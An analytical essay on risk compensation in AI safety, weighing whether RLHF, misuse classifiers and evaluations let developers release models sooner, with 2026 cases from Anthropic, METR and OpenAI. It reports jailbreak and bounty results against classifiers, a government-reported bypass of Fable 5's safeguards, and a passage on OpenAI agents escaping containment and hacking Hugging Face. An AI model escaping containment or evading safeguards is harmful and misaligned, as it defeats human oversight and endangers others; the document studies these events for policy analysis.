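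Anthropic discovered that it had been too optimistic about one of its safeguards. It uses misuse classifiers, models that screen requests or outputs, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, adds that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that it afterwards raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low".

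For eleven months, Anthropic made decisions using an estimate of this risk that was too low. Discovering the mistake made its estimate more cautious, but neither account shows that the mistake led it to release a model sooner. The gap applied to contractors rather than the general public, which presumably limited the danger.

### When developers share a measurement

If several developers judge the same danger separately, the most optimistic one may go ahead while the rest hold back. The commenter who doubted that developers show "meaningful restraint" thought that agreement about the risk would matter a great deal if they ever did. The commenter also thought that a lot of technical safety work already helps people agree on how large the danger is and how much each safeguard reduces it. Such work could be valuable even where developers offset more than 100 percent of a safety gain. Trammell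 replied that, if so, concern about risk compensation is a reason to keep safety work focused on building that agreement.

Suppose five developers could each release a system with a true risk of 2 percent, and each has a limit of 1 percent. Each runs its own tests and has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the risk is below the limit. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

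1 − 0.8^5 = 67 percent

If all five rely on one shared assessment with the same error rate, the chance falls to 20 percent.

But when the shared assessment is wrong, all five go ahead together. The average number of releases is one in either case, so sharing doesn't help if every release adds the same danger. It helps if the first release does most of the harm, or if it would start a race that drew in the other four. Otherwise, the shared assessment has to be more accurate than the separate ones to help. An error rate of 10 percent would halve the average number of releases.

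METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards shared measurement. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four companies took part. The assessment was a pilot, and it is too early to say whether it brought the companies' views of the danger closer together.

### METR and the speed of Anthropic's research

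Later in 2026, METR checked Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

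A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the increase. A developer that went by its best estimate would place 1.97 below the threshold, but one that kept a safety margin of even 2 percent would place it above.

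In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that describing the speedup as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as below two. Its criticism therefore concerned how close Anthropic was to more dangerous systems, not the company's view of its existing ones.

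METR published its own estimate the same day. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. After eleven weeks with access to internal data, the uncertainty was still so large that a developer's rule for handling it could matter more than the best estimate.

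The review made public statements about the risk more cautious. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said that it had met it, because of what it expected from future models. But METR's findings came almost four months after the July models that the review covered, too late to affect earlier decisions about how to use those models.

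METR had anticipated part of the problem. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to show it. The review also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. A developer that used a safety margin would have to widen it in response to this kind of criticism, while one acting on its best estimate could ignore the criticism as long as the conclusion was right.

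Measurement can also get worse as models improve. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning its models scored too well for the tests to be useful in comparing them. The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. If it used a margin, losing these tests should have slowed it down.

The episode also shows why evidence about risk is hard to share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that many outside researchers changed their minds after reading METR's assessment. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October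 2026* (2026). The details most likely to convince an overconfident rival of the danger might also help it speed up. A trusted evaluator can publish its conclusions without those details, but then the rival has to accept the conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them.

### Evaluations and release decisions

Worrying evaluation results have led a developer to restrict at least one recent model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. This was more cautious than a general release, though it did not withhold the model entirely.

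METR's evaluation of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was more reassuring. METR (2026) judged in September, before the release, that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but that it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic included the findings in its November report on the model. The result may have made the company more comfortable with releasing the model, but METR's summary doesn't describe any change of plan.

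For bad news to slow a developer, the limit must also stay in place. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects companies to change a threshold if they cross it in a way that seems harmless.

Cases like these probably make evaluations seem to restrain companies more than they do. Outsiders can see when a company holds a model back after a bad result, but they can't tell when a good result led a company to release a model it would otherwise have delayed.

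## Safety techniques that made AI systems fit to release

A developer that releases a stronger model soon after a safety advance hasn't necessarily accepted more risk to do so. The advance might have made the model more capable or more attractive to customers, which would have benefited the developer even without a risk limit. A gain is evidence of risk compensation only if it depends on the limit.

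### Three routes from safety research to speed

| Route | What the technique changes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | What the model can do | Does the model score higher on capability tests with the technique than without it? |
| Usefulness | How much customers want the product | Would customers choose the version with the technique if both versions were equally capable? |
| Offset | Whether the model meets the developer's risk limit | Would a developer indifferent to risk still gain? If not, the gain comes from the limit. |

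The main test is whether an indifferent developer would adopt the technique, meaning a company that wants revenue but doesn't care what harm its models do to other people. It would adopt a technique that made its models more capable or more popular. It would have no use for one that only made a model safe enough to release, because it would have released the model anyway.

Many techniques work through several routes at once. Suppose a technique lets a cautious developer release a model four months earlier, and would let an indifferent developer release the same model one month earlier. Spillover and usefulness then account for one month, and the risk limit accounts for the other three:

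Speed from offset = cautious developer's gain − indifferent developer's gain

The subtraction assumes that the technique is equally useful to both developers. The indifferent developer is imaginary, so its gain has to be estimated from how the technique changes a product and what companies say about their release decisions.

Even a company indifferent to harm would pay to stop its chatbot from insulting users, because insults would lose it customers.

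### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. People write examples of good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are meant to predict what people will choose:

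Chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being the one a person prefers. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance. The developer then trains the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

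RLHF has roots in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano worked on it from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible alignment strategies involved people judging what a model does. But he didn't think all RLHF research was good, since some of it might not address a real alignment problem.

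RLHF was also commercially valuable. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train the InstructGPT models. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model that much smaller is far cheaper to run, so a company indifferent to risk would have wanted RLHF too. The gain was mostly in usefulness, because the small model was better at doing what people asked but didn't know more.

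### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF and released it in November 2022. By January, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to an analysts' note cited in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Another commenter argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that OpenAI's models had improved considerably between the two. He thought that training on examples of good dialogue, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. In his view, ChatGPT impressed people because they had underestimated language models, and they would have realized this anyway by the time GPT-4 appeared.

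Two other OpenAI models allow a rough test of spillover. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and it trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano described the difference between them as real but modest. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data or used other methods on the later model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

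Average performance may also be the wrong thing to compare. One commenter guessed that RLHF improved good answers only modestly but did more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent bad answers. The critic of RLHF called Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023, "economically unviable", relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it for a few months without RLHF. If that guess was right, the chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product.

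ChatGPT is weak evidence for Trammell's suggestion in *Notes on risk compensation* that RLHF may have led to risk compensation. The bad answers that worried companies in 2022 were also bad for business, so a company indifferent to safety would also have needed something like RLHF.

### Christiano's estimate and the replies

The critic estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano at first found that unreasonable, but said he could probably agree once he learned that the critic was assuming total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. The extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of that total. He guessed that an increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

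The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, assuming that the new money would go more directly into AGI research than most AI investment does, and allowing for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. The critic also worried about the number of companies in the race, because Google and Microsoft seemed less careful than the existing leaders. Another commenter replied that large companies like these might support regulation, since they could afford its costs better than smaller rivals.

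These estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, not for RLHF. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies at least four to eight weeks for RLHF. Christiano's figure for RLHF would be well below his one to four weeks for ChatGPT, because he thought another training method would have worked about as well.

They also disagreed about whether someone else would soon have used RLHF. Christiano thought the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT would have done this or something equally good without his work. The critic answered that the team's leader, John Schulman, was also motivated by safety, and that adoption by a company without links to people like him would have been better evidence. One commenter argued that if others would have done it anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, good or bad. Someone pointed out in reply that doing things sooner still matters,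 which is true of the harm as well as the benefit.

Christiano did find one criticism compelling. He had expected RLHF to lead quickly to more advanced alignment methods, but most of those didn't work well even on models as large as GPT-3. He had underestimated the model size they needed by about two orders of magnitude, so he could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. If so, starting early improved safety less than he had hoped, regardless of how it affected the pace of AI.

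### How far safety and capability research overlap

RLHF may be an unusual case. In a passage that a commenter quotes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that safety researchers should account for only a small part of capability progress, because they are few and aren't trying to speed it up. The discussion also mentions two much larger advances that didn't come out of alignment research: the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and pre-training on large amounts of text.

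Safety research can still advance capability in less obvious ways. Some researchers build models that deceive or cheat, to study these behaviors before they become dangerous. One commenter objected that the most realistic examples would need the same abilities that would make a future system dangerous, so building them would advance capability.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether safety tests measure anything other than capability. It compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with a general capability score based on standard tests. Many of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. But the correlation doesn't show that safety research made the models more capable, because larger models may simply answer the questions in a safety test better. The study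 is therefore stronger evidence that safety is badly measured than that safety research increases capability.

More recently, the AI Futures Project wrote that most research will probably mix safety and capability work, and that companies know far more than a regulator about which is which. Its assumption about spillover implies that computing power used for safety research advances capability one fifth as much as the same amount used for capability research. On that assumption, half of the remaining capability progress under its proposed minimum shares would come from spillover, because companies would use five times as much computing power for safety as for capability.

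The project also suggests measuring spillover by having auditors estimate how much a company would gain from using the results of its safety research in its most advanced models. The government would then adjust the required safety share based on that estimate. Until something like this exists, nobody knows whether one fifth is too high or too low. The question matters much less for a technique that doesn't change the model.

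### How misuse classifiers work

A misuse classifier either is separate from the model it guards or reads that model's internal state without altering it. To train one, the developer first writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about which requests are acceptable. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a model that should help with college chemistry homework but not with making certain banned chemicals. The developer then generates artificial conversations from the rules and trains the classifier to tell which are acceptable.

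The first version of constitutional classifiers (Sharma et al., 2025) cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also required 23.7 percent more computing power and made the model refuse another 0.38 percent of ordinary requests.

The original Constitutional Classifiers system judged requests and answers separately, so an attacker could sometimes make each look harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but took 50 percent more compute, so the researchers added a first stage that uses little compute and decides which conversations need the full classifier.

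In an early version of the two-stage system, the first stage was a model about one third as expensive as the full classifier. It checked every conversation and passed on about 10 percent. If running the full classifier on everything costs 1, this system costs

1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43

The final version instead uses a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes while it writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute and forwards 5.5 percent of conversations, so the system's compute is about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of the previous version's, in line with the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

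Paid attackers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained harmful answers to more than five of the questions. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
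|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. The drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt older design in the table. The saving in computing power is clearer, since the final version adds only about 1 percent to the computation needed to run a model.

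The robustness figures are less certain than they look. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. In the paid tests, no single attack got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in full detail. Experts working outside those tests later found attacks that did, using considerable effort and automated tools.

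A developer indifferent to risk would have no use for misuse classifiers, which cost money, occasionally block harmless requests, and don't make the model more capable. If a better classifier lets a developer release a model sooner, that is because a risk limit, either its own or one imposed by someone else, would otherwise have delayed the release.

### Classifiers and dangerous biology

Anthropic promised in 2023 not to release certain models until it had safeguards that could contain them. That promise was first really tested in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. In the company's own tests, Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons.

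Anthropic's release standard required such a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the most likely ways someone could use a model's help to obtain a weapon. Classifiers that block answers as the model writes them were a central obstacle. Anthropic also searched past conversations for misuse, paid people to report jailbreaks, and planned to retrain the classifiers when it found new jailbreaks.

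Anthropic released Opus 4 at the same time as it introduced the safeguards, so people outside the company could not see any delay in the release while the safeguards were being prepared. In 2026, there was a delay that outsiders could see.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. During testing, the model had found and exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026).

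In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Anthropic said it eventually wanted users to have models of this class but first needed better safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It planned to test these safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately made the safeguards broad to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, although most biology and chemistry questions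 went to the weaker model.

In more than 1,000 hours of testing, an outside bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of dangerous requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such attacks, so it aimed to make them take enough time and resources that they could be caught before anyone used them widely.

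Anthropic also gave selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. This comes close to the comparison that the tests require. Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in sessions where the classifiers didn't intervene, and worse where they did. The misuse classifiers therefore didn't make the model more capable or useful, but they let Anthropic offer it to everyone.

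Another of Fable 5's classifiers blocked attempts to collect the model's answers in bulk to train competing models. Anthropic worried that the copies would lack safeguards, but even a company indifferent to safety would have a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its product.

### The suspension and the August update

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models because of a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, and restored Fable 5 on July 1 after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass had revealed no capability that weaker models lacked, and acknowledged that the new classifier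 flagged harmless coding requests more often.

In this case the government set the limit. If the new classifier helped persuade the government to lift the controls, a company indifferent to safety would have wanted it too, because without the classifier the company had no product to sell.

In August, Anthropic made the biology classifier more precise, which reduced the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also explains that the first version was so broad because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the public release by "weeks or months".

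Anthropic's August update also shows how a developer can trade safety for usefulness within a single safeguard. A more accurate classifier can catch more dangerous requests with the same number of false alarms, or catch as many with fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their systems to the same false-alarm rate on a standard set of conversations, so any improvement went into robustness. The August update reduced false alarms instead. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocked harmful and ambiguous requests, but it didn't say whether the classifier missed more or fewer of them than before.

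### Offset, caution or both

Anthropic's account of the broad biology classifier is unusually direct evidence of offset. By that account, the company released Fable 5 with the classifier in place and would have held the model back longer without it. A developer indifferent to risk would have had no reason to wait, with or without the classifier.

The same events also show the kind of restraint that offset requires. Anthropic kept a valuable model from most customers in April and accepted a worse product in June. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards.

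Whether the public ended up safer is a separate question. Suppose that misuse of the weaker public model causes one unit of expected harm a year, and that the stronger model would cause 20 units if it had no safeguards. If classifiers redirect a share f of dangerous requests to the weaker model, the harm after release is

f × 1 + (1 − f) × 20

| Dangerous requests redirected | Expected harm |
|---|---|
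| 90% | 2.90 |
| 99% | 1.19 |
| 99.9% | 1.02 |

The classifiers prevent most of the harm that releasing the stronger model without them would have caused. But if the classifiers didn't exist, the company would have kept that model restricted, and the harm would have stayed at 1. The system with classifiers falls back on the weaker model, so it can't be safer than the weaker model alone.

The example leaves out two things that could lower the total. The new safeguards could also protect the weaker model, and Glasswing's members had two months to fix software before the public release. If these reduced all the harm in the example by 20 percent, the total would be 0.95 after a release with 99 percent redirection and 0.80 without the release, so the release would offset 76 percent of the safety gain. The result is sensitive to f, which nobody has measured for attackers who are really trying to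 cause harm.

This calculation also assumes that the safeguards would exist even without the release, but the prospect of releasing Fable 5 was probably one reason Anthropic put so many people to work on them. If so, accepting the extra risk from the release was part of what it took to have the safeguards at all.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that a leading company can show that responsible practices are possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that this strategy leads rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. Classifiers support Amodei's argument better than many techniques would, because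 they are among the easier ones for rivals to adopt, but they do little about the danger from models inside a company.

That danger grew during the year. In August, Anthropic was heavily using a stronger model it called Model 2 for coding and generating data and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Safeguards can also be a reason to continue research. After OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If Anthropic was right about its safeguards, better safety techniques spared it a delay.

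Amodei disclosed in a November 30 essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. In the same passage, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he said the pause had delayed some launches. He also announced a separate delay in training the next model. According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that build its models, to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers probably slow capability research, so the company is giving up some speed to get the safeguards.

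The pause makes the effect of the next improvement in classifiers easier to interpret than that of most safety advances. Anthropic has said in advance which technique is missing and what it is holding back, so a release soon after the classifiers improve would be strong evidence that the improvement made an earlier release possible. To work out how much of the safety gain the release offsets, outsiders would also need to know how much misuse gets past the new classifiers and how much more harm that misuse could do with the new models.

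## Whether safety concerns hold developers back at all

A safety technique can speed up a developer only by removing a delay caused by safety concerns. If those concerns push a model's release from June to August, even a perfect technique can bring it forward by only two months. If they cause no delay, the technique's full safety benefit goes to lowering risk.

The developer in the first worked example accepts a 2 percent risk and plans to stop at step 10. It then gets a technique that halves the danger of every step, so it now wants to continue to step 20, where the risk is 2 percent again. But if its chips and money run out at step 12, it has to stop there with a risk of 1.2 percent, an offset of 20 percent. If they run out at step 10, the offset is zero.

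### The objection and Trammell's reply

A commenter under *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI developers showed "meaningful restraint", by which the commenter meant holding back a lot from what they could achieve if they weren't worried about safety. The commenter saw no such restraint in 2024 and thought it might never appear, because the world might go "full steam ahead until it gets death or glory". In that case, safety work would simply be good.

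Trammell largely agreed that in 2024 safety concerns weren't keeping developers far below what they could build, because he thought even the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. But he saw a good chance that this would change. Once developers can build systems that carry large risks but promise utopia if they work, they are more likely to stop well short of what is possible, and compensation should then be stronger.

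Safety research done before developers become cautious can still contribute to an offset later. In the scenario the commenter described, developers become cautious one day but hold back less than they would have, because earlier work on building AI safely has left them less worried. A technique published in 2024 could therefore have lowered risk at first and still speed up development years later.

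### What companies held back in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in August after its AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then it also had early evidence suggesting that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra and delayed its wider release. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that it also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause affected much of OpenAI's model development and lasted two weeks, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

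In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than those in the Hugging Face attack, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

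Amodei wrote that pacing meant companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. It didn't mean halting training. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first by itself, which was to give evaluators employee-like access. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third was to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Evaluators can check whether a company is holding back, but giving them access doesn't slow development.

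*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have a cost but thought it would be worth it. He had also told employees that OpenAI could slow down alongside other developers, though some of them might not agree.

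Statements like these are weak evidence of restraint. Berkowitz finds it hard to imagine companies restraining themselves with so much money at stake, especially if they aren't sure their competitors will. One venture capitalist thought Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. But Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

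Anthropic's measures in November were more concrete. It delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Nolan reports that the staff it had already moved to safety and security will stay there indefinitely. More staff are now joining them, including several senior leaders.

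These measures take time and people that Anthropic could have spent on capability, so they are better evidence than an essay. Still, the company's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, which suggests investors didn't expect the measures to cost it much.

### What a six-week delay amounts to

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of that time.

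The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, which it uses to estimate how much a given policy would delay particular milestones. As Lifland explains, Anthropic is delaying one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can presumably keep improving their methods and running experiments, so the later run would benefit from that work and recover most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

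Both figures can be true, because customers may get the next model up to six weeks late while the research that leads to dangerous capabilities is delayed by only a few days. By the same estimate, a safety technique that made the delay unnecessary would have brought dangerous capabilities forward by two or three days at most.

The figure covers only the training delay, not the staff transfers. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) counted those transfers among several costly steps that made this more than a delay. The figure also doesn't measure how much safer the six weeks make the next model. If better security prevents someone from stealing the weights, the benefit could be large even though the date hardly moves. Anthropic may also extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

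Another commenter wondered whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, a company indifferent to risk would have followed the same schedule. Someone replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham delay after such a public statement.

The 14-day wait may slow research more. Lifland projects that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland projects that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the requirement began in January 2027 and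 applied to every small improvement in a model. These delays are all medians, and the range of possible outcomes is wide.

A short wait matters more than a longer delay to one training run because it recurs with every new frontier model. The wait slows research most when progress is fast, as does the AI Futures Project's rule on older models.

Releases also remained frequent. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, had Fable 5.1 by September and published its report on Mythos 5.2 in November. METR found that the company's research sped up over the same period. Anthropic therefore didn't halt development, but it may still have held back. A company that moves quickly might move even faster if it ignored the risk, and outsiders can't observe how much faster.

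Whether a safety technique can shorten a delay also depends on the reason for the delay. Amodei writes in his second essay that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice in ways that aren't obvious. If the company would have had to accept the delay anyway, for example because it lacked chips, a safety technique would not shorten it.

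### Release, internal use and training

A developer can hold back when it trains a model, uses it internally or releases it to the public. Different safety techniques affect different kinds of restraint, and some kinds aren't affected by any.

| Activity | Example from 2026 | What ends the restraint | Could a better technique end it sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anthropic's pause on general release | Better misuse classifiers | Yes |
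| Internal use | Anthropic's 14-day wait | The end of the 14 days | No, unless Anthropic drops the rule |
| Training | Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks, and enough progress on security and alignment | Only if the delay would have lasted longer than six weeks |
| Training and internal use | OpenAI's August pause | Stronger defences, after two weeks | Yes, if OpenAI was waiting for them |

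The 14-day wait works like the fixed schedules described earlier. If researchers find a better safety technique on the third day, the model becomes safer and the company still waits until the fourteenth. But because the wait is an experiment, the company might end it if it came to feel safer.

Suppose a company trains a model for four months and then uses it internally for three, spending the last month waiting for a misuse classifier. If the classifier is ready a month earlier, the public gets the model after six months instead of seven. But the company was already using the model for its own research, so the earlier classifier speeds up only the public release, not the development of the next model.

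Anthropic's research accelerated in the same year that it kept Mythos Preview and then Model 2 from the public, so restrictions on release evidently didn't prevent rapid progress inside the company. Lifting those restrictions would therefore probably add little to that progress directly.

However, a gain in release safety could also speed up training indirectly. An earlier release brings in money that can pay for more chips. Safety work also occupies people who used to build models, and a better technique could let some of them return to their old teams. Anthropic's decision to move its staff indefinitely makes such a return less likely in the near future.

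OpenAI responded to its August problems by securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and doing more alignment research. If such measures for controlling AI agents inside a company prevent the next escape, they may also prevent the next pause in training, whereas misuse classifiers for the public product would prevent neither.

### The case that safety progress and restraint support each other

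Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks capability restraint complements safety progress because it gives safety research the time it needs. He disagrees with people who think the AI safety community should effectively give up on technical progress and concentrate on slowing development.

On this view, safety research can also be a reason for restraint. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are far more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's calculation of the best time to launch superintelligence, more productive safety research can also make waiting worthwhile, although very fast research shortens the wait again.

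Carlsmith estimates how much a delay must reduce the risk from AI to be justified. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, waiting another year would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least a few years.

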